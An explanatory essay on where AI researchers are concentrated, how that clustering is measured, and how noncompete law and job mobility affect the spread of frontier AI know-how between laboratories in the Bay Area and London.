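# Geographic clustering of AI researchers and its consequences for AI governance

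## Where AI researchers work and how concentration is measured

The people who design and train the most capable AI systems work in a few metropolitan areas, near their employers. Outside China, the largest group is in the San Francisco Bay Area and the second largest is in London. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and a frontier laboratory is a company that builds them. A hub is a metropolitan area with a large share of an industry's firms and specialists. Economists have studied hubs for more than a century, mostly to learn why some regions grow richer than others. Hubs also matter for AI regulation, because a government can most easily apply its laws to companies and people on its own territory.

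### The map in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, lists a San Francisco address but Delaware as the state of incorporation, so a laboratory need not be incorporated where its researchers work. Google and Meta have their main campuses a short drive to the south. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, began as a London start-up and still has its headquarters there, which largely explains why London ranks second.

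The American companies are now adding to that London group. Anthropic has taken space there for 800 people, about four times its current London staff, and OpenAI has opened its first permanent British office, as Constantin (2026) reports in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*. Together, all AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025 and 130,000 in 2024.

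Smaller hubs usually depend on one or two companies or a strong university. Paris has Mistral, the leading European developer of language models. Seattle has Microsoft and Amazon. Montreal has Mila, an academic institute that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. Toronto has the model developer Cohere and the Vector Institute. Canadian governments and companies backed the Vector Institute with $100 million in 2017 because foreign universities and firms kept hiring away Canada's best researchers, according to *The geography of AI*, a study for the Brookings Institution think tank (Muro and Liu, 2021). In China, DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Hangzhou, Tencent in Shenzhen, and ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in Beijing.

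Staff numbers by city are incomplete, but Anthropic's are among the easier ones to find. The company planned to double its New York staff to 1,000 during 2026, and that office was already its largest outside San Francisco, according to *消息称Anthropic扩张美国纽约办公室，员工规模将翻番至1000人* in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. It had more than 50 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Anthropic Inks 24K SF Kendall Square Lease*. In Zurich, it has rented space for about 150 workplaces, according to a report in the newspaper Tages-Anzeiger cited in FinanzNachrichten's *Presse* (2026). These figures cover all staff, including salespeople and lawyers, and the Zurich figure counts desks that may still be empty.Zurich's desks are probably more likely to be for researchers than New York's, since the Zurich office concentrates on research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic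 to triple international headcount, add offices following latest funding round* (2025).

The commercial property firm CBRE, using a much broader count, put the number of workers with AI skills in the United States and Canada at 751,000 in June 2026. CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026) places 98,699 of them in the Bay Area, 67,949 in and around New York, 41,591 in Seattle and 33,419 in Toronto. Most of these people do not work at frontier laboratories. They include programmers who build AI tools for banks, hospitals and shops.

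### Why firms cluster, and why a lead lasts

In his *Principles of Economics* (1890), the English economist Alfred Marshall gave the three classic reasons why industries cluster geographically, with the manufacturing towns of Victorian England in mind.

- **A shared pool of skilled workers.** Specialists move to places where many employers want their skill, and employers open where the specialists already are. An engineer who knows how to keep a training run going across tens of thousands of chips can leave one Bay Area laboratory for another without moving house.
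- **Specialised suppliers.** Some services are too narrow to live off a single customer but can live off twenty. In AI these include investors who understand the field, lawyers who draft its contracts and firms that prepare training data.
- **Knowledge spillovers.** One firm benefits, without paying in full, from knowledge that another firm produced. Much of this is tacit knowledge, know-how that people carry but nobody has written down, such as which training methods fail at large scale. It travels when people talk or change jobs.

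Economists call the productivity gains from clustering agglomeration economies. The supplier argument is probably the weakest of the three for AI, because laboratories get their most expensive input, computing power, over a network from data centres that can be a thousand miles away. The other two depend on how freely people change employers. California makes changing employers easier by refusing to enforce noncompetes, contract terms that bar an employee from joining a rival for a set time.

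This explains why a place with an early lead keeps it, but not why the Bay Area gained that lead over, say, Boston. Each firm that arrives adds to the pool of workers that attracted it, which makes the place more attractive to the next firm. A laboratory that left on its own for a cheaper city would save on rent, but it would have to persuade every recruit to move to a city with only one AI employer. To avoid that problem, the firms would have to move together, and nobody is in a position to arrange it.

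In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) measured how long places keep an early lead in a technology, looking at US technologies in general. They searched about three million patents for two-word phrases that were absent from ordinary English before 1970, kept the phrases that recurred in heavily cited patents, and used Wikipedia to discard those that did not describe a technology. That left 1,286 technologies. For each one, they identified the "pioneer locations", the leading metropolitan areas that together produced at least half of the early patents. They then searched job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 for the same phrases and found 51 million advertisements that mentioned at least one.

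For the technologies that company executives discussed most with investors, Silicon Valley and the corridor from Boston to Washington made up 56% of all pioneer locations. Jobs in these technologies then spread slowly to other areas. The measure of spread was the coefficient of variation, which falls to zero when every metropolitan area has a share of a technology's jobs in proportion to its size. At the observed pace, it would take more than 50 years to reach zero. A pioneer location's advantage would last about 31 years in low-skill jobs, meaning occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, and about 45 years in high-skill jobs.

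The wording of the advertisements helps explain the gap. Kalyani and colleagues separated jobs using a technology from jobs researching, developing or producing it. Much of the spread came from low-skill jobs using the technology, while research and development jobs stayed in and around the places where it began.

These durations are extrapolations, because ten years of advertisements cannot show a 45-year decline directly. The estimates combine technologies of different ages and extend a straight line. Applying them to frontier AI also requires a starting date. The study dates the emergence of machine learning to 1994, with New York, Seattle, San Jose and San Francisco as pioneers. Their high-skill advantage would then end around 2039 if machine learning behaved like the average technology. Treating large language models as a separate technology that emerged in the late 2010s would make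 the end date more than twenty years later.

Distance may matter less than this picture of slow outward spread suggests. *The Changing Global Division of Labor in Software* (2026) models how long a new programming skill takes to reach cities around the world, allowing for each city's size, its distance from the skill's origin and how many of its developers already work on related skills. Bengaluru is nearly 14,000 kilometres from San Jose, but how quickly a new skill arrives there depends on the city's stock of related skills. This fits where AI is concentrated fairly well, since London, Toronto and Montreal all had strong machine-learning groups before the current boom. However, the study covers programming skills in general, and a skill that any developer can learn from public code spreads more easily than a laboratory's unpublished methods.

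### Two Brookings surveys

The best-known attempt to measure AI clustering inside the United States is the 2021 study by Muro and Liu, and it is now a historical document, with data that end in 2020. They collected seven indicators for 384 metropolitan areas:

- federal research grants to universities for AI projects
- federal AI contracts with private firms
- papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences
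- AI patents
- companies that sell AI products
- job postings that ask for AI skills
- online career profiles that list AI skills

They divided each figure by population and sorted the areas with k-means clustering. This method treats every metropolitan area as a point $x$ whose coordinates are its indicator values, and looks for $k$ groups $C_1, \dots, C_k$ that make the following sum as small as possible:

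$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the average of group $j$. The algorithm starts with provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The analyst has to choose $k$, so the number of tiers is partly a matter of judgement. Muro and Liu tried every number from three to nine and chose five, which gave the grouping they found most informative.

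The top tier consisted of the Bay Area's two metropolitan areas, San Francisco and San Jose, which had about a quarter of the country's AI conference papers, patents and companies. Together with 13 "early adopters", they had about two-thirds of the nation's AI assets. The lower tiers were 21 areas that relied largely on federal research money, 87 "potential adoption centers", and 261 areas with no significant AI activity. Because the indicators are per head, the early adopters include Lincoln, Nebraska, and Santa Fe, New Mexico, as well as New York and Boston. This method can make a small town with one busy employer look like a hub.

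The study is also a flawed measure of where researchers physically work, because it counts a company's papers at the company's headquarters and a patent at its owner's address. A paper that Google staff wrote in New York is therefore counted in the Bay Area. The opposite error can occur when a Seattle company employs researchers in Palo Alto, but because so many large technology firms are based in the Bay Area, the method probably inflates the region's share overall. Kalyani and colleagues avoided this problem by using inventors' addresses.

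The successor report, Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), by Mark Muro and Shriya Methkupally, sorts 195 larger metropolitan areas into six tiers using 14 measures of talent, innovation and adoption. San Francisco and San Jose are again the only two in the top tier, now called "Superstars", followed by 28 "Star Hubs". In the report, the Bay Area accounts for 13% of all AI-related job postings.

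The Bay Area's quarter share in 2021 and 13% share in 2025 don't show that it lost half its share in four years. The 2021 figure covers papers, patents and companies, while the 2025 figure covers job postings, which mostly track the use of AI. These measures already differed widely in the 2021 data, where the 87 potential adoption centers had 36% of AI job postings but only 15% of the conference papers. Muro and Liu counted a posting as an AI job if it asked for at least one skill on their list, and the top AI employers in their early-adopter areas included Capital One, Deloitte, American Express and Disney. *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index*, by the labour-data company Lightcast, reports that most AI postings are for jobs outside information technology and that this share is still rising.

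The Bay Area's share rises again when the definition is narrowed to generative AI. Brookings found in *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* that nearly a quarter of job postings for generative AI, then still a young specialty, were in the Bay Area in the year to July 2023.

The Bay Area's share of the broader AI workforce may be falling. CBRE estimates that the number of AI-skilled workers in the United States and Canada grew by 45% in the year to June 2026. The Bay Area would have had to add about 30,600 workers to maintain its share. CBRE puts the gain at "more than 20,000", so the region's share probably fell even though its lead in absolute numbers grew. Kalyani and colleagues would predict this pattern for jobs that use a technology, and it is compatible with research staying where it was.

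These sources are also less independent than they look. The 2025 Brookings figures use job-postings data from Lightcast, as CBS News noted. The 2021 figures came from Emsi, and Kalyani and colleagues used Burning Glass, but those two companies later merged to become Lightcast. If its software misses jobs that companies fill through personal contacts, which is how laboratories often hire senior researchers, all three studies miss those jobs.

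### The location quotient

A raw share says little without the size of the place. The usual correction is the location quotient, which divides a place's share of some activity by its share of all jobs. A value of 1 means the place has exactly what its size would predict. For the Bay Area, Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report* gives both numbers from the 2025 study, 13% of AI postings and 2.7% of metropolitan employment:

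$$LQ = \frac{13\%}{2.7\%} \approx 4.8$$

AI job postings are almost five times as common in the Bay Area as expected for its size. InnovationMap reports that the Star Hubs have 54% of postings and 46% of employment, and the remaining shares are calculated by subtraction.

| Metropolitan areas | Share of AI postings | Share of metropolitan employment | Location quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area (2) | 13% | 2.7% | 4.8 |
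| Star Hubs (28) | 54% | 46% | 1.2 |
| All others | 33% | 51.3% | 0.6 |

The 28 Star Hubs together have four times as many AI postings as the Bay Area, but they are very large, and as a group they are only slightly more specialised in AI than the average metropolitan area. Measured concentration also depends on where the area's boundaries are drawn. According to Bay Area Metro's *Bay Area leads AI careers*, a study by the website CoworkingCafe put AI work in metropolitan San Jose alone at more than six times the national average, though the study used its own definition of an AI job.

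Dividing the Bay Area's quarter of conference papers by the same 2.7% employment share gives a research quotient of about 9, nearly double the figure for postings. This quotient is rough because the papers date from 2019 and 2020, while the employment share is more recent. Muro and Liu also count company papers at headquarters, which raises the quotient by an unknown amount. Paper counts exclude work that the frontier laboratories choose not to publish.

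## How noncompete law affects the movement of AI researchers

Noncompetes can weaken two advantages of clustering that Marshall described: the shared pool of workers and knowledge spillovers. English courts, unlike California's, enforce some noncompetes, so the rules differ between London and the Bay Area.

### Gilson's explanation of Silicon Valley

The best-known argument that this difference matters compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the belt of technology firms around Boston. In 1965 Route 128 had roughly three times as many technology jobs as Silicon Valley. By 1975 Silicon Valley was about 15% ahead, and over the next 15 years it added three times as many technology jobs as Route 128. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, attributed this to culture in *Regional Advantage* (1994). Staff turnover at Silicon Valley's electronics firms averaged more than 35% a year in the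 1970s, and employees took ideas with them when they moved. One engineer told Saxenian that you could "quit your job on Friday and have another job on Monday". Engineers around Boston expected to spend their careers being promoted within one large company.

In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the law professor Ronald Gilson accepted most of this account but argued that the two cultures came from differences in contract law. Under section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, a contract that restrains anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business is "to that extent void". The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Massachusetts courts, like those of most states, enforced a noncompete if its length and geographical reach were reasonable. Employers there asked for preliminary injunctions in ten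 cases decided between February 1994 and July 1996, and won eight.

In Gilson's view, trade secret law could not explain the gap because it gave employers about the same protection in both states. That protection was also weak, since an employer has to prove that a former employee used or disclosed a particular secret, which is hard when the employee took only experience. A noncompete requires no such proof because it stops the move itself. After a year or two away, what the employee knows about a fast-changing technology is of little use to a rival, and in frontier AI six months may be enough.

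If job-hopping is so good for a region's firms, why don't they simply leave noncompetes out of their contracts? Gilson's reply is that they face a collective action problem. In a simplified version, a region has $n$ identical firms. A firm that lets its staff leave freely gives each other firm a benefit $b$, in recruits and know-how, and bears a cost $c$ in lost secrets. If $m$ of the other firms let their staff leave, the remaining firm earns

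$$mb - c \ \text{ if it frees its staff,} \qquad mb \ \text{ if it binds them.}$$

Each firm earns $c$ more by binding its staff, whatever the others do, so every firm binds and earns zero. If all $n$ firms freed their staff, each would earn $(n-1)b - c$, which is 4 with ten firms, $b = 1$ and $c = 5$. But a firm that bound its staff while the other nine freed theirs would earn 9, so an informal agreement to free staff would not last. Section 16600 removes the option to bind. Silicon Valley's early employers took legal action against people who left, and they accepted job-hopping only after those efforts failed.

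In the model, the ban can also do harm, because free movement leaves every firm worse off if $c$ is larger than $(n-1)b$. Real firms also differ from one another, and a laboratory well ahead of its rivals has more to lose from departures than it can learn from new recruits. It might prefer that every firm bind its staff with noncompetes, even if the region as a whole would do worse.

California's ban on noncompetes is a historical accident. In 1872 the legislature adopted a civil code that the lawyer David Dudley Field had drafted for New York, which never enacted it. Field's comment on the noncompete clause cites disputes over the sale of a share in a steamboat and the sale of a law practice, and does not mention employees. The rule's age supports Gilson's case, since a law from 1872 can't be a product of the electronics industry's culture, but it doesn't rule out the many other differences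 between California and Massachusetts as explanations.

### Do people move more when noncompetes are void?

The economist Rob Valletta pointed out in *On the Move* (2002), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco letter, that Saxenian's evidence on turnover came largely from interviews with executives. For *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer looked for better data in the Current Population Survey, a US household survey that since 1994 has asked people each month whether they still work for the same employer. The paper compared college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry with similar men in computer clusters elsewhere. Living in Silicon Valley raised the chance of changing employer in a given month by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly 40% of the average rate.

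Computer workers elsewhere in California changed jobs about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests a statewide cause. But outside the computer industry, Californians did not change jobs more often than other Americans, even though section 16600 protects them too. Fallick and colleagues had reason to expect this because, in their model, job-hopping is beneficial where it quickly moves talent to the firm with the best innovation. The same pattern could arise if California's computer firms were unusual for reasons unrelated to the law.

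Michigan offers a cleaner test, because there the law changed while the place stayed the same. The state had banned noncompetes since 1905. In 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed the old ban along with other statutes, apparently without noticing. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patent records to follow inventors from one employer to the next. They compared the change in Michigan with the change in states that continued not to enforce noncompetes:

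$$\text{effect} = (M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}) - (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}})$$

Here $M$ is the rate at which Michigan inventors changed employers and $S$ is the rate in the comparison states. Subtracting the second difference removes trends that affected all these states. The estimate also controls for possible troubles specific to Michigan's car industry. Michigan inventors' mobility fell by about 8% relative to the comparison states. It fell more sharply among inventors with firm-specific skills and among those who worked in narrow technical fields, a description that fits many frontier AI researchers.

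Later work that pools many changes in state law finds larger effects. After a typical increase in enforceability, the share of inventors who change employers falls by 31% within five years, according to an article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy. At venture-backed firms, it falls by 64%. Firms also cite their own earlier patents more and other firms' less, as one would expect if fewer people were bringing in outside knowledge.

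These figures are hard to apply to frontier laboratories. Patent records show a move only when an inventor patents at both the old and the new employer, and the laboratories keep much of their best work secret. Most of the evidence also comes from inventors in other industries. The direction of the effect is probably the same for AI researchers, but nobody has measured its size.

### The case against the California story

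In *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020), the legal scholars Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman dispute the standard account, arguing that noncompete law cannot adequately explain why Silicon Valley and Boston diverged and that Boston's decline as a centre of innovation has been exaggerated. They also doubt that the well-known empirical studies show that noncompetes reduce mobility and thereby reduce innovation. In theory, they argue, an employer who expects staff to stay has more reason to train them and share valuable information with them, a benefit that Gilson's followers tend to neglect.

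The decline of minicomputers, rather than noncompetes, may explain Boston's troubles. Its large technology firms made minicomputers, and personal computers destroyed much of that market. Comparisons of more states are also inconclusive. Among 15 states with large technology sectors, Valletta found unusually fast job growth in computer services between 1995 and 2000 in California and Colorado, the two that banned noncompetes, but also in Arizona and New Hampshire, which allowed them. Washington State allowed them too, and did well largely because Microsoft was there.

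Some evidence supports the training argument. The UK Department for Business and Trade, in its *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses* (2025), cites a finding that training to improve or add skills rises by 14% when a place goes from no enforcement of noncompetes to average enforcement. It is less clear how much this matters at a frontier laboratory, where much of what researchers learn comes from doing the work.

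The claim that noncompetes reduce mobility is now well supported, and it doesn't depend on Gilson's history of Silicon Valley. The Michigan study and the research on many states support it independently of that history and of each other. The claim that section 16600 made Silicon Valley is much weaker, because it rests on a single comparison of Silicon Valley with Boston. *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2023) uses changes in state law that are plausibly unrelated to local economic conditions, and finds that stronger enforcement reduces innovation, with larger losses among the most novel patents. This directly challenges Barnett and Sichelman's view that the benefits of noncompetes might outweigh their harms.

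### What still holds researchers in California

An employer in California can still sue over trade secrets. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI had hired its staff to obtain source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. The complaint described what departing employees had allegedly taken, but it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI itself. Gilson described the same difficulty of proof in 1999.

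Suing the employee can work better, at least for a while. In a separate case, xAI accused a former engineer of copying files, and the court temporarily barred the engineer from generative AI work at OpenAI. While it lasted, the order had much the same effect as a noncompete, although xAI had to present evidence about particular files to get it.

Some courts outside California have blocked people from starting a new job even without evidence that they took anything from their old employer. In a 1995 case under Illinois law, Gilson recounts, PepsiCo kept a manager out of a job at Quaker Oats for six months. The court reasoned that the manager could not help using what he knew of PepsiCo's plans for its sports drink. Gilson warned that this "inevitable disclosure" doctrine could have the same effect as noncompetes in California. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in 2002.

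Deferred pay also discourages researchers from leaving. Laboratories pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments over several years. A researcher with $8 million in shares vesting evenly over four years gives up $4 million by leaving after two. Retention bonuses have a similar effect when employees must stay until a certain date to collect them. California courts have struck down terms that take benefits away because a former employee joined a competitor, including one in a pension plan in 1965. An employer can avoid that problem by making payment depend on staying, regardless of what the employee does after leaving.

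A rival can overcome this restraint by paying the researcher the $4 million itself. Unvested shares therefore discourage moves to small start-ups more than moves to Google or Meta, which can afford to compensate the researcher. A new employer cannot, however, shorten a noncompete by paying the researcher more.

State law governs most noncompete cases, so a researcher in New York may have to obey a clause that would be void in San Francisco. The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, adopted a nationwide ban on most noncompetes in 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside before it took effect. In September 2025 the commission abandoned its appeal and opened a public inquiry into noncompetes.

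### Waiting periods in London

Britain allows noncompetes that Google cannot impose on its researchers in California. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used six-month noncompetes for some of its AI staff in Britain, and noncompetes of up to a year for some senior researchers. The company often applied them as garden leave, during which departing employees still receive their salary but may not work for anyone else.

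Moving to California does not reliably cancel a noncompete signed elsewhere. Gilson describes a manager at Ferrofluidics, a New Hampshire maker of seals for chip-making equipment, who moved to California hoping to escape his noncompete and started a competing business there. Each side rushed to court in its own state. Ferrofluidics got there first, and a New Hampshire court enforced the clause for three years. Since 2024, a California statute has declared noncompetes void regardless of where the employee signed them, but an English court does not have to follow it.

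English law begins from the position that a noncompete is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. In practice many people obey clauses that a court might reject, because the losing side in a lawsuit generally pays the winner's legal costs. About 5 million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete, typically of around six months, according to the Department for Business and Trade. Its working paper set out four main options:

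- a limit on length, such as three months
- a complete ban in employment contracts
- a ban below a certain salary
- a ban below a certain salary combined with a three-month limit above it

A ban that applied only below a salary threshold would exclude most frontier AI researchers, who earn far more than any threshold under discussion. The working paper acknowledges that such a ban would do less for innovation, and suggests the combined option to reach higher-paid sectors, including technology and AI.

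The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, endorsed the combined option in its February 2026 response to the working paper. It opposed a complete ban because highly paid employees can negotiate better terms and more easily afford a few months without work. That is a good argument about hardship, but it has little to do with the spread of knowledge, because a rival laboratory loses the same months of a researcher's time regardless of the researcher's savings. The regulator also cites Gilson's article as evidence that California's ban helped Silicon Valley succeed, without mentioning the objections to it.

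In September 2026 Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind staff, published an open letter signed by 20 AI founders. The letter called for an end to noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave, according to *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026). British start-ups and investors complained that California's ban on noncompetes put them at a disadvantage.

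At a summit in Manchester on 9 October 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation on noncompetes. *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026), a note from the barristers' chambers 11KBW, quotes him as saying that they should no longer be a "barrier to hiring for our most promising start ups". He also set the goal of making Britain "the world's leading innovation nation". The announcement gave no details of how the law would work.

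The financial sector had already objected in February, when TheCityUK warned in *Our response to the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) working paper* (2026) that the proposals could undermine the government's own aims of a more dynamic labour market and more innovation. After Burnham's speech, financial and consulting lobby groups asked the government to reform noncompetes instead of abolishing them, according to Ingham's *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (2026). Any change will require primary legislation, and no bill appears to have followed so far. The Budget in late October gave employers little clarity about the promise, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

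It is also unclear whether a new law would cover garden leave. The previous government's 2023 plan to limit noncompetes to three months, which it never enacted, expressly excluded paid notice periods, as the law firm Macfarlanes noted. The Competition and Markets Authority lists garden leave among the more targeted alternatives to a noncompete. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will also look at long notice periods, but that is not yet a commitment to limit them. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to respond to a ban by using more garden leave.

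Replacing noncompetes with garden leave would cost most employers money, because they would have to pay people who were not working. For a company with Google's resources, six months of a researcher's salary is small compared with the value of keeping that researcher's knowledge from a competitor. A law that banned noncompetes but still allowed garden leave could therefore change very little for the researchers whom London's AI start-ups most want to hire.

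## Whether clustering speeds the spread of AI capabilities

The claim is that a laboratory's technical lead shrinks sooner when its researchers live near its rivals' researchers and often change employers. This combines two ways that knowledge can spread. Researchers who change employers take their tacit knowledge with them, even if they move from London to San Francisco. Researchers who live near each other can also exchange ideas over dinner without changing jobs. Because living close together also makes changing jobs easier, evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

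Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that spies hardly needed to steal the laboratories' methods, because people discussed them at San Francisco parties, and that a Chinese laboratory could also offer $100 million to someone who knew them. He estimated that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, although only dozens at a given laboratory needed the details of any one breakthrough. He argued that keeping the secrets could be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power.

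Aschenbrenner's main worry was China, but rival American laboratories would also learn secrets at the same parties. One of his examples suggests that companies in a hub can keep secrets. Quantitative trading firms, which also cluster in a few cities, protect methods that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. But many of them use noncompetes, which California does not enforce.

### Evidence from other industries

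Knowledge leaves few traces when it passes from one person to another, so economists often use patent citations as a substitute. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, asked whether inventors cite patents from their own area unusually often. For each citing patent they found a control patent of similar age in the same technology class that did not cite the earlier one. The difference between two shares measures the effect of location:

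$$\text{localisation} = p_{\text{citing}} - p_{\text{control}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of patents that come from the same area as the earlier patent. The control removes local citation that arises only because an industry is concentrated in the area. Citing patents still came from the same metropolitan area more often than control patents did, and the effect faded with time.

Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean later found that the effect within the United States disappeared when they matched patents by much narrower technology classes. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, repeated the test on far larger samples and found that this held for older patents but not for newer ones. For patents granted in 1976, 8.1% of citing patents and 7.3% of the most closely matched controls came from the same metropolitan area, a difference that could be due to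 chance. For patents granted in 2006, the figures were 14.1% and 9.4%, so location had become more important even as the internet made long-distance communication cheap.

Citations cannot show whether knowledge spread through a conversation or a job change. In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) isolated conversations by using smartphone location data from 2016 and 2017 to estimate how often workers from different firms in Silicon Valley were in the same place at the same time. Their sample covered 18,360 offices of patenting firms within 50 miles of Stanford University.

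Firms arrange meetings with people they want to learn from, so a simple correlation between meetings and citations would exaggerate the effect. Atkin and colleagues therefore looked at how often workers from neighbouring firms in unrelated industries crossed paths. If these workers meet often, the roads and cafés between the two sites probably bring other people together too, whatever their work. Using only this variation, the researchers estimated that removing a quarter of face-to-face meetings would reduce citations between firms by about 8%, so being near other firms has a real benefit, but most citations would remain without those meetings.

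Proximity may also matter only at very short distances. *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* reports on 251 start-ups at an American technology hub that assigned offices at random. A start-up was more likely to adopt a web technology if a nearby start-up already used it, mainly because people in neighbouring offices socialised. Beyond 20 metres, start-ups on the same floor had no more influence on each other than start-ups on different floors. Rival AI laboratories do not share office floors, so their researchers would have to learn from each other outside work.

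There is stronger evidence that clusters make inventors more productive, but this doesn't show that clusters spread capabilities. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 inventors and found that they produced more and better patents after moving to a city with many inventors in their field. If a hub made all its laboratories equally more productive, their ranking would stay the same, and the hub would help them stay ahead of laboratories elsewhere rather than spread capabilities to those laboratories.

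### What is known about AI workers

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, studied whether companies gain from hiring AI workers who come from firms with many such workers. They searched 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI-related keywords, which identified about 1.2 million AI workers, and traced their moves into listed US companies. For each company they calculated an "AI pool":

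$$\text{AI pool} = \sum_i p_i \times \frac{\text{AI workers at firm } i}{\text{all workers at firm } i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the company's AI hires that came from firm $i$. A company that hired half its AI workers from a firm where AI workers made up 10% of staff, and half from a firm where they made up 2%, would have a pool of 6%. Among companies with similar capital, materials and staff, those with larger pools had higher sales.

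Wang and colleagues describe this spillover as two to three times larger than the one from other information technology (IT) workers, but it is larger only relative to each group's share of the workforce. The AI spillover contributed about 0.5% to productivity, compared with 2% to 3% for IT in earlier studies, but AI workers were only about 0.2% of the workforce and IT workers about 2%. Dividing contribution by workforce share gives 2.5 for AI and 1 to 1.5 for IT.

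The results changed little when Wang and colleagues excluded companies based in California, which suggests that people also carry useful AI knowledge between firms outside the main hub. Their finding that the gains come mostly from hiring from "flat" organisations, with few layers of management, is less convincing. They measure flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of levels in the hierarchy, and the number of levels cannot exceed 12. A firm with 100,000 employees and 12 levels scores about 8,300, while a start-up with 100 employees and two levels scores 50, so the measure may mostly capture size.

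*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps job moves among listed firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, using records from the same data company, Revelio Labs. In 2022 the top tenth of firms received 73.0% of the AI workers who changed employers, up from 55.8% in 2010. Other hiring was more concentrated, with the top tenth receiving about 83% throughout the period.

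The leading firms also changed more often in AI than in other fields. Li and colleagues defined a core of firms that attract workers from other well-connected firms. In the United States, 72.6% of the core firms for AI workers stayed in the core from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% of the core firms for other workers. This fits the idea that leads in AI are hard to keep, but the figures measure a lead in recruitment, and the data end before most of the current competition in language models.

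The British company Zeki tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, including frontier laboratories. In its data, about 60% of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) or OpenAI (14%), according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as a "single, tightly connected ecosystem" whose companies hire from the same small pool.

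Job changes could extend the lead of the strongest laboratories, rather than help the others catch up, if the strongest attract people from the others and lose few of their own. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one it lost, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta three. By the third quarter of 2026 Google DeepMind was hiring only about two for each one it lost. Google's models had already lost the top places on leaderboards when the language-model pioneer Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026 and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic days later (Kahn, 2026, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*).

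None of these studies measures how fast a frontier technique passes from one laboratory to another, or how much distance slows it. Measuring that would require knowing when each laboratory first used a technique and whether it learned the technique from a new employee. Zeki's published figures show which company people joined but not whether they stayed in the same city, so the figures cannot separate the effect of people changing employers from the effect of laboratories being close together.

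### How long could a secret last?

An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose 20 people at a laboratory know a method, and each has a 10% chance of joining a rival within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^{20} = 1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of changing employer, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. Distance is not part of this calculation, so a hub matters here only because it raises each person's chance of changing employer.

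The 10% is a guess, but it seems reasonable. Nolan reports that 13 of the 29 people who wrote DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein structures, have since left the company. Over about five years, that is roughly 11% a year. If 60% of leavers join a major rival, as in Zeki's data, each person has about a 7% chance of doing so in a given year, and the chance that at least one of 20 people does is about 77%.

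A six-month noncompete delays each arrival by half a year. At 10% per person, the chance that the rival has hired at least one of the 20 changes as follows:

| Time since the discovery | No noncompete | Six-month noncompete |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 65% | 0% |
| 1 year | 88% | 65% |
| 2 years | 99% | 96% |

The noncompete makes a large difference to a lead of a few months but almost none to a lead of two years. The table assumes that people leave just as often when they have to wait before joining a competitor. The Michigan evidence suggests that some would stay, which would slow the spread further.

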